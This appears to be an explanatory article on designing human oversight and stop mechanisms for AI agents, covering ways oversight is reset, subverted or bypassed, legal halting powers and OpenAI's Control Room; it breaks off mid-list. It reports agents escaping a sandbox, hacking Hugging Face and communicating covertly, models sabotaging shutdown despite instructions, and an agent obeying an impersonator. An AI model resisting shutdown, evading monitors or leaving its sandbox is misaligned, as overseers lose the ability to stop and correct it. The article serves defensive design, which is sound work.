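# Human-Directed Oversight Tools for Powerful AI Systems: How They Can Be Reset or Subverted, and How to Design Against It

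## What an oversight tool does and how control can be lost

An oversight tool is the software, hardware and procedures that people use to observe an AI system, judge what it does and stop it when necessary. The supervised system is the AI system that the tool monitors and can stop. An overseer is a person with the duty and authority to judge that system and intervene. Some oversight tools are as simple as the stop button on a factory robot, while others are large infrastructure through which every request to a company's AI models must pass. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines Article 14 in detail.

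Oversight is harder when the supervised system is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools such as code, accounts or networks. An agent's bad action may take effect before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. Overseers can rely on the fact that agents need inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. Without inference, an agent can make no new decisions, although a program it has already started may keep running.

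### Observe, decide, intervene, record

An oversight tool has four functions. First, it observes the supervised system by gathering logs, outputs and other traces of activity. It often includes a monitor, which is a program (frequently another AI model) that reads the activity and raises alerts. Second, it supports a decision on whether the system may continue, which an overseer makes at the time or someone has set in advance as a rule. Third, it intervenes by halting a job, correcting an output or withdrawing access. Fourth, it records what happened, what people decided and which orders are still in force.

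Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe nearly the same sequence as a control loop. Overseers monitor, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide and intervene. The intervention changes the situation, so they return to monitoring to see whether it worked. The paper also divides monitoring into three requirements. The relevant cue has to reach the overseer in time, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A log that contains the evidence but makes it hard to find meets only some of these requirements.

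Their scheme places documentation under deciding, as a record of reasons for later audits. Documentation matters more than that for agents, because a stop order, a recorded instruction that a given system or job may not continue, exists only in the record. OpenAI's Control Room, which tracks research jobs, depends on such an entry. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room marks a stopped job as terminated. If someone deletes that entry, the job may run again even though nobody has decided that it should.

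### Overseeing a system and controlling it

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", terms that regulators and researchers often use interchangeably. It starts from research on company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. In AI, control is operational, takes place before or during a system's operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place either after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it aims to find failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid future ones.

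The controller of a car's fuel injection pump provides control without oversight, because the pump works too fast for anyone to supervise and engineers must fix its limits in advance. A review of last month's incidents is oversight with no control. Anomaly detection falls between the two. Manheim and Homewood class it as passive oversight, since nobody watches continuously, but it prevents harm only if the person who gets the alert can intervene. They conclude that preventive oversight always needs control. A monitoring dashboard alone therefore lets a company observe and record what goes wrong, but not prevent it.

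Manheim and Homewood use stricter vocabulary than is common. Gaube and colleagues, for instance, count intervention as part of oversight. Manheim and Homewood admit that the line is not always where one expects it. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end, which can be described as a machine plus an overseer or as a single system that includes a person. They let management choose between these descriptions, provided it documents which risks the arrangement addresses and how it might fail. An oversight tool in the full sense has to do both jobs, so it must meet the requirements of both.

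Control and oversight both have demanding requirements. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge the case in real time. According to control theory, the system must also be known and give sufficient feedback. Oversight after the event works only if people can detect failures, and it limits the damage only where they can undo or repair it. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but nobody can undo the leak of a file. Manheim and Homewood warn against relying on either oversight or control for many of the autonomous systems now proposed, because nobody can set limits against failures that nobody has imagined. Their paper is a conceptual review without experiments and does not prove that supervision of such systems must fail, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular arrangement is enough.

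### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues' framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, has two layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system that does or helps with it, the people who use that system, and the organisation around them. The oversight layer has matching parts: the task of reducing risk, the technology that supports this task, the people who do it, and an organisation with its own rules and time budget.

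Their example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The task layer includes the scan, the software and the emergency doctor who reads the result. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and the program that flags likely misdiagnoses for her. The layers are defined by role, so a radiologist who uses the software and also overrides its mistakes works in both.

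The oversight layer in turn has at least three levels:

- **Real-time oversight** follows single outputs or actions and can halt or override them before harm occurs. For agents, this is the overseer who stops a job.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at patterns over days or weeks and changes the system, the task or the organisation. An engineer at this level might notice that the same kind of job keeps triggering stops, and have the model retrained.
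- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer can require a change that the engineers would rather postpone.

Work passes between the levels. A real-time overseer who finds a risk she cannot reduce flags it to the systemic level, but the flag achieves nothing if nobody is on duty there. Gaube and colleagues turned the scheme into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This is decent evidence that the template finds gaps on paper, but the four cases did not measure whether organisations that use it suffer fewer harms. The framework is also weakest for systems with many interacting agents. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight of such systems may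 be infeasible, and that they may need containment built in before deployment.

Drawing the oversight layer separately helps designers list the ways its technology can fail. People who describe oversight as "a human in the loop" rarely write that list.

### What the overseer needs

A tool can have all four functions and still leave its overseer unable to control the system. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

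*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A spectator lacks it, and so does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to pick an action that reduces the risk. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

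*Self-control* means the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion removes it, and boredom can too. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention wanders.

To have *fitting intentions*, the overseer has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. A manager whose bonus depends on the system's output may not want that enough.

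Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which a person is morally responsible when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On their theory, an overseer is effective when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If a company appoints an overseer but gives her a button that does nothing, she lacks causal power and so is not responsible for the resulting harm, whatever her job description says. Gaube and colleagues warn that in this arrangement the overseer becomes a scapegoat and everyone else has an illusion of control.

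Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions program need different things. That is fair for a philosophical definition, but an engineer still has to work out separately what "sufficient" means as a number of seconds or a list of permissions.

### A company with a million actions a day

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents under one oversight tool. Each agent takes 1,000 actions a day, such as editing a file, sending a message or changing a customer's account. The tool therefore has to cover 1,000,000 actions a day. If the agents work evenly around the clock, a person could follow one agent, which acts about once every 86 seconds, but not all 1,000, which together take between 11 and 12 actions a second.

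Hiring enough people to review every action would be impractical. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. At that pace, the company would need about 508 people a day, each working eight hours without a break, to glance once at every action. Grading is a different task from watching agents, and a routine file edit may take less thought than an exam answer, but no plausible correction for these differences makes full human review attractive. The company therefore has to let monitors select what its overseers see, so the overseers' knowledge is limited by the quality of that selection.

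Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure when nothing better exists. Coverage is the share of the supervised system's activity, or of its routes to action, that the oversight tool reaches. Suppose the company's tool covers 90 per cent of harmful actions, detects 90 per cent of those it covers, and leads to a timely remedy for 90 per cent of those it detects. The product is about 0.73, so more than a quarter of harmful actions get no timely remedy, even though each team involved can report a figure of 90 per cent.

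### Five ways of losing control

Any of the four functions can fail while the others keep working, so a loss of control is often hard to notice. The table lists five ways control can be lost, with examples from the invented company.

| Way | What happens | Example | Function it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | The tool returns to an earlier or default state, which may erase stop orders, limits or records | After a restart the list of stopped jobs is empty, and a halted agent resumes work | Record, and with it every earlier intervention |
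| Subversion | The tool gives wrong information or fails to act while it appears to work | The dashboard shows an agent as halted while the agent is still running | Observe or intervene |
| Bypass | An agent acts through a route that the tool does not cover | An agent uses an account that nobody connected to the tool | Observe and intervene, on that route |
| Delay | The stop comes too late | The order to halt arrives after the payment has left the bank | Intervene |
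| Disuse | People stop exercising judgement | An overseer approves every request without reading it | Decide |

An oversight tool that has been reset is easy to mistake for one that is working properly. It starts normally, answers every query and finds no stop orders, because the reset erased them. Engineers often design safety equipment to fail closed, that is, to deny permission whenever the oversight tool is unavailable or uncertain. This is a sound defence against a tool that has crashed, but it gives no protection against one that has been reset or subverted, because that tool still responds and gives wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty.

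Bypass leaves the tool intact and its reports accurate for the actions it records. The company's log may contain 1,000,000 harmless actions while one more went through the unconnected account, and even a careful reading of the log won't reveal it. The coverage figure can mislead in the same way, because a company that has overlooked a route will also have left it out of the total.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a recent case of delay, in which an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, staff had an alert within fifteen minutes, so observation had worked and most of the time passed between the alert and the stop. In the invented company, one agent can take about 104 further actions in two and a half hours,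 and the whole fleet can take more than 104,000. Whether a stop comes too late depends on the harm. Manheim and Homewood use the term "speed mismatch" for harm that arrives faster than the people or the machinery can react, so a delay that is tolerable for a misfiled document may be too long for a bank transfer.

Unlike the other ways of losing control, disuse becomes more likely when the system performs well. Sterz and colleagues draw on research into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The bias is most likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational to spend one's attention elsewhere, and a long run without bad consequences produces what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The button still works and the alerts still arrive, but the company's overseer no longer makes any decisions.

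Control may be lost through an accident or through the actions of an outsider, an insider or the supervised system itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written partly at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats oversight as a target for criminals, hostile states, disloyal or coerced staff, and AI agents that attackers have compromised. A 2026 incident suggests that agents may also escape control without an attacker's help. According to Clubic, nearly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. An agent may need only a route to its goal that the oversight tool does not cover.

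An empty list of stop orders permits the same jobs whether a software fault or a saboteur emptied it, but the cause matters a great deal when designing a defence. Unrelated accidents seldom coincide, whereas a deliberate adversary can search for the gap that remains after the first repair and make failures happen together. Insiders pose a further problem because a malicious overseer may have full causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and lack only the fitting intentions. Every improvement to the tool's reach then increases the damage this person can do with it.

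## Deciding what the tool must reach and who commands it

Before anyone writes code, the builder of an oversight tool has to decide what the tool can cut off and who may use it, because the two answers affect each other. A tool that reaches every agent's inference, network and credentials lets an overseer stop a bad agent quickly, but one disloyal employee with the same access could halt the whole company or restart every stopped agent without telling anyone.

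### An inventory of routes

The builder first lists every route by which the supervised system can act, including those that stay open after someone stops the agent itself, and notes who controls each route and whether the tool can cut it. Here is the list for the invented company with 1,000 agents, assuming it rents its model from an outside provider and runs the agents' programs on rented cloud servers.

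| Route | What continues if the overseer cuts only inference | Who controls the route | Can the tool cut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Nothing new from this model | Model provider | Yes, by withdrawing the agent's access to the model |
| Running processes | Programs that the agent has already started | The company and its cloud provider | Yes |
| Credentials | Keys and logged-in sessions, which work for any program that holds them | The company and the services that issued them | Only those on record |
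| Networks | Traffic from programs that are still running | The company | Yes, on its own network |
| Other agents it has started | Their work, if they use another account or model | The company or another provider | Only those on record |
| Instructions already sent to outside services | Payments, orders and messages | The bank, supplier or mail service | No |
| Copies of the model elsewhere | Everything | Whoever runs the copy | No |

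*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) names six sites at which someone can halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these sites, and a halt at one leaves work going on at the others. If the model provider stops answering, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the company closes one tool, the program may try another. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that staff need to learn what the agent did, and it stops nothing outside the building. The company should therefore cut inference and outbound traffic first and leave the machines on until someone has saved the logs.

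Any such list is probably incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through a shared store of software components. Perez adds this channel in a footnote, as a site missing from his own list of six. A builder can therefore list every place where one agent can leave something that another reads. It also helps to ask people outside the team, because the cloud provider's invoice may include a server that nobody remembers, and the bank has its own list of who can authorise payments.

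### A payment that outlives its agent

Gulf News illustrates the hardest row of the table with a hypothetical agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent afterwards may not cancel the instruction. In a version with illustrative details added, one of the company's agents tells the bank at 10:00 to pay €40,000 to a supplier that does not exist. A monitor raises an alert at 10:02, and the overseer stops the agent at 10:03. The dashboard correctly shows that the agent has halted, but the bank still makes the payment at 10:30 because it has needed nothing from the agent since 10:00.

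No improvement to the stop button would have helped here. The company could instead place its own queue between its agents and the bank, and hold each payment there for 15 minutes. The overseer's stop at 10:03 would then freeze the payment too. This would delay every legitimate payment by 15 minutes, so the company might hold only large payments and payments to new recipients. For payments it does not hold, the inventory should list a telephone number at the bank and the name of an employee who is authorized to recall a payment.

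Customer records need similar care, since stopping the agent does not correct the changes it has already made. After a stop, staff have to find out which actions are complete, which are pending and which they can still cancel. If they restart the agent before finishing this check, it may build on its earlier mistakes.

### The British advice on emergency controls

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. According to the fullest account, Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. It warns that ending an agent's process may not be enough, and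 that organisations may also need to restrict network access quickly and cut communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their model.

Each of these cuts makes up for a weakness in the others. Ending the process does little if a second program is already running, but that program can't reach the bank without a network. If someone restarts the agent on another server by mistake, it can't make new decisions there without a link to the model.

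The NCSC counts credentials, including keys and logged-in sessions, as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of things it could damage. It recommends that every agent have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. A security specialist interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* also favours credentials that expire. Expiry limits the damage if the overseer leaves a credential out of the inventory. If that credential lasts one hour, a program working at the usual pace of the company's agents can use it for about 42 more actions before it expires.

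The NCSC also recommends denying network connections by default and permitting only the necessary ones. The inventory then lists the connections somebody has allowed, rather than only those somebody has noticed, and a forgotten connection does not work. The NCSC warns that agents may still find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it advises several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration.

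The NCSC based this advice on its own experiments and on recent incidents, and it expects good practice to change as evidence accumulates. Until formal guidance replaces the advice, each organisation has to define "immediately" in seconds for every route in its inventory.

The tool cannot reach copies of the model that other people run. Jason Rebholz, who heads a company that tracks agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. This is sound advice for a company, but governments still have to deal with the copies.

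### Four powers over the tool

Whoever commands an oversight tool can stop an agent, let a stopped agent resume, change the thresholds at which the tool raises an alert or acts, and reset the tool. Many administrator accounts carry all four powers together. Separating them matters because their misuse does very different damage:

- **A wrongful stop** interrupts useful work. People notice it quickly and can usually reverse it.
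- **A wrongful resumption** puts a possibly harmful agent back to work.
- **A wrongful change of threshold** hides future trouble, and nobody need notice for months.
- **A wrongful reset** may erase every stop order and limit at once, so it can combine the damage of the other two changes across the whole fleet.

#### Why stopping should be easy and resuming hard

An overseer rarely knows whether an agent is doing harm. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *H* the further harm that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of the interruption. Stopping is better on average when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If a stop would prevent €200,000 of harm and the interruption costs €2,000, the overseer should stop the agent as soon as *p* exceeds 1 per cent. A rule that requires proof, or a signature from an unavailable manager, would delay the stop long past that point.

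Resuming is different from stopping because, while the agent is halted, people can read its logs and find out whether the suspicion was right. The harm from waiting another hour is fairly predictable, whereas an agent that resumes too early may do something irreversible. The person who approves the restart should therefore have evidence that the cause of the stop is gone, and should preferably not be the person whose project is waiting.

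Aviation regulators work this way. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before any finding of cause. The order set no date for the fleet's return. As Perez recounts, the agency lifted it only in November 2020, and each aircraft then needed specified corrections before it could fly again.

Perez wants public orders against AI systems to give reasons, identify the activity they cover, and specify the conditions for resuming that activity and who may certify that they have been met. A company can include the same items in its own stop orders. He also wants public orders to expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Expiry protects firms from a government that forgets or overreaches, but it would be a mistake inside an oversight tool, because the agent would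 restart without anyone having decided that it was safe. The company can instead set a date for reviewing the order and keep the agent halted until the review is complete.

#### Thresholds and resets

Overseers who face hundreds of false alerts understandably want to raise the threshold, and so does a manager whose agents keep stopping. Their complaints are useful evidence, but someone who gains nothing from fewer alerts or stops should approve the change. The record should show the old value, the new one and the reason.

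A reset should require two people's approval, because it can undo the decisions of every overseer who has ever stopped an agent, and a single approver might be malicious, tired or, as Ditz and colleagues consider, under coercion. If each approver would accept one bad request in 50, and they judge independently, both will accept only one bad request in 2,500. Independence is hard to achieve because each approver may rely on the other, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring case, and a second approver who trusts the first adds almost no protection. The approvers should therefore come from different teams, and each should see the list of stop orders that the reset would erase. The tool's state also needs technical protection, or an intruder could reset it without either person's approval.

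Two-person approval can delay an urgent repair, but the delay is tolerable if the agents stay halted until the second person responds. Stopping an agent should never require a second person's approval.

#### Why no AI system should hold these powers

Perez argues that the mechanism for checking and carrying out a stop order should work independently of the agent being stopped. The agent should not be able to decide whether a valid order binds it, or to disable the mechanism. The mechanism must also verify who is giving the order, because an attacker can take over a system that obeys anyone who sounds convincing.

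Giving the powers to a different AI system is risky, even though it could run continuously and read faster than any human overseer. The two models may share a weakness, and the supervisor may act on instructions hidden in text that the supervised system has written. The July attack on Hugging Face also involved agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. This doesn't show that an AI supervisor would side with the agents it supervises, but it is a reason not to assume that AI systems are independent of one another.

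Speed is the best argument against having a person command every stop. A person can't react within a second, so some stops have to be automatic. The company can write a fixed rule that halts an agent when a monitor's score passes a set level. People choose the level and remain responsible for the rule, while the monitor supplies only the score. A faulty or manipulated monitor can cause wrongful stops, which are disruptive but visible. The monitor cannot resume an agent, change the level or reset the tool.

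### Named people and the cost of wrongful stops

People may not use a stop control even when everyone has access to it. Perez describes an accident at a railway station near Boston on 27 February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

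An oversight tool needs somebody whose job is to use it. The NCSC recommends naming the individuals or groups responsible for each agent's activity. Its earlier guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, advises organisations to decide before deployment who owns, approves and monitors an agent and who can stop it. Engineers may know how to disconnect a system without knowing which customers this will harm, so business staff should help write the plan for doing so.

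Those at the top of a company who can stop its AI systems also need some independence from its revenue. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a four-person committee at OpenAI that can halt the release of new AI systems. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight as its chairman a formal commitment. He sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation but not on that of the for-profit company, though he may observe the for-profit board's meetings. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, so outsiders cannot tell how freely it uses its authority. The committee's power covers releases, so a company needs other people to stop an agent that is already running.

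Under the formula for stopping, an overseer who acts when the probability of harm is 1 per cent will be wrong about 99 times in 100. At €2,000 each, 99 mistaken stops cost €198,000, almost as much as the harm that the one correct stop prevents. If an interruption costs €100,000 because a hospital's appointments depend on the agent, she should, by the same formula, wait until *p* exceeds one half. Easy stopping therefore depends on keeping *C* small, which means halting only the agent causing the problem and having another way to do its work.

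Broad stops can do damage that outlasts them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, which a court blocked as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department then issued a second order to the same effect. Perez cites a study that put the losses at roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs. The department may still have been right to worry about other rigs, but it had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

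A graduated response reduces this drawback. Congressman Ted Lieu describes his proposed halting law as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". But a graduated response is slow, and an agent that keeps finding other routes can use the time between restrictions. For fast and irreversible harms, it is safer to stop everything involved and then release the parts that prove harmless.

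OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts. According to Gulf News, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This means they should pause it when in doubt, which is the right default. Half an hour is still a long time for the invented company, whose agents together take nearly 21,000 actions in that time.

A company should count its wrongful stops and try to make them less disruptive. But it should not punish overseers for wrongful stops they made in good faith, because an overseer who has lost a bonus over one false alarm will hesitate at the next alert.

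### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez has collected the best available data on whether people lack the means to stop AI systems or the authority to use them. He developed his method on 80 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and then applied it to 1,400 others. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded every incident independently under rules he had fixed in advance. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. If no feasible stop existed, Perez recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing. He resolved disagreements by a set procedure and decided the hard cases himself.

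AI was central to 1,213 of the incidents. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its own product. Agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from kill switches, meaning technical cut-offs built into the system.

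In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had provided for it. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology. The COMPAS algorithm is a typical example of missing authority. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its errors, because no institution was responsible for suspending it.

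The balance reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agentic cases in which nobody had provided a stop. His figures also imply, though he does not say so, that an unused stop was more common than a missing one. Of the 120 agentic incidents in the database, something stopped the system in about 38 and no stop existed in 35. In the remaining 47 or so, a stop was available and nobody used it. A company that buys better technology but appoints nobody to operate it therefore addresses the smaller part of the problem.

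These numbers should be treated with caution, partly because language models coded the incidents. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60 per cent. After correction for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perez points out that this measure is too severe when most cases fall into one category. That is a good defence of the finding that nothing stopped most systems, but it applies less to feasibility, where the cases are more evenly spread. The models were also sometimes wrong when they agreed. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

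The split between authority and technology is even less reliable. There is no figure for how well the models agreed on it, and it depends on a convention that counts deepfakes and similar content as a failure of law. The catalogue consists largely of things that went wrong, so it would seldom include a stop that quietly prevented harm. There is very little evidence on software agents, which account for only 6 of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, compared with 15 for vehicles and 8 for robots.

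### Who can legally order a halt

Perez also read 40 legal and voluntary instruments for governing AI, from statutes to company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI. Three of these, the EU AI Act and one law each in Korea and Vietnam, deal with halting a system that is already running. The other four provide for suspending a service or revoking a licence to use it. No instrument in force covers the servers that run an agent, the processors or the power supply, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service. Perez does not claim his survey is exhaustive, and 13 of the 40 instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, so the proportion with a binding requirement is weak evidence about the world's laws as a whole.

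Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that an overseer can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state, which the Act does not define. The deploying organisation appoints the overseer who has the power to press that button. Authorities can order a system off the market, and the European Commission can require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, but no public body may operate the stop itself. The deployer must also suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk, a judgement it bases largely on the provider's instructions.

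These duties are not yet in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Representative Ted Lieu and his Republican colleague Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

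The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown order, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials would verify its compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. Defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

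The bill would fill the largest gap Perez found in American law by giving a public authority power over a running system. But the Secretary may act only after an incident has happened, and the bill sets neither a time limit for an order nor conditions for resuming operation. The definition of a covered incident also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test, so a company could argue that a repeat would fall outside the law. The government could answer that the test ended once the agents left the controlled environment, but it would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency.

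Lieu said on 6 August that Congress should pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In early October the bill was still before a House subcommittee.

**The Senate bill and California.** IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. It too remains a proposal. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order in 2026 that asked experts for recommendations on emergency shut-offs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shut-offs work. This request gives no official the power to halt a model, and Gulf News rightly treats it as progress on safeguards, not as evidence that a reliable shut-off exists.

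For now, then, an American official who wants to stop an AI system has to find a power that legislators wrote for something else.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It had given Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Perez describes the order as an export-control directive that the government has never published.

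The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers. A builder could have found this gap in advance by asking, for each group an authority might want to cut off, whether the tool could block that group alone.

To justify the stop, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, but it disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Outsiders can't judge whether the stop was wrongful or prudent without the government's evidence.

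The models came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, the government validated the fix, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The 737 MAX went through a similar sequence of halt, repair, check and conditional return, but the law had already settled who could ground the fleet and who could release it. Anthropic and the government had to work out the conditions for the return while the models were offline.

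## Building a stop that does not need the AI's cooperation

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 by cutting off access to it, which would have worked however the model behaved. A company that runs its own agents also needs a stop that works however they behave, because the overseer needs it most when an agent misunderstands an order, malfunctions or resists.

### Three places for a stop

An overseer can tell the agent to stop, send a command to the program that runs it, or have the infrastructure it depends on reject its requests.

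Telling an agent to allow shutdown is the easiest method and the least reliable. Perez summarises experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish their task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above anything a user types. The trials were artificial and do not show how often agents resist in ordinary use, but they are reason enough not to make a stop depend on an instruction.

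An agent may also obey the wrong person. In another case Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

It is better to give the stop command to the program that carries out a model's output than to the model itself, because the model can't act without that program. When a user asks a model to send an email, the model only writes a request, and the program with access to the email account sends the email. That program is conventional software, so an overseer can halt it whatever the model writes.

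Many cancel commands still depend on the program's cooperation. *Cancel a job*, a page in the software vendor Galtea's documentation, describes a typical one. The command removes a job that is still waiting in the queue. If the job is already running, the command sends a signal, which the program detects at its next checkpoint. The program then starts no further work but leaves work already in progress as it is. A program that hangs before its next checkpoint never detects the signal. The operating system can end such a program by force, but this reaches only the process that the overseer has identified, and may leave its work half done.

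The third method is to withhold something the agent needs repeatedly, such as inference, a network connection or a valid key. The infrastructure refuses the next request, so neither the agent nor its program has to receive, understand or carry out an order. This method needs the least cooperation because only the infrastructure has to work, provided that the agent cannot alter it.

OpenAI had another reason to choose this method. According to Raj, its research jobs run on decentralised code that changes often, so that code is a poor place to put a critical safeguard. Inference runs through fewer code paths, which are uniform, so engineers have fewer places where they must implement the stop correctly.

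Suppose the invented company's 1,000 agents run on 40 different programs, each with its own stop function, and each function has a 99 per cent chance of working. If the faults are independent, the chance that all 40 work is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent. About one fleet-wide stop in three would leave at least one program running. A single gateway with the same reliability would fail about once in 100 attempts, but each failure would affect every agent at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several safeguards at once. The company should therefore keep the stop functions in its programs as a backup.

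### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects every research job that uses inference, including training, evaluation and data processing. It has three parts: the job's code, which researchers write and run; the inference engine, which runs the model on graphics processors; and a central service that keeps track of jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of how they work together:

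1. **Registration.** A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
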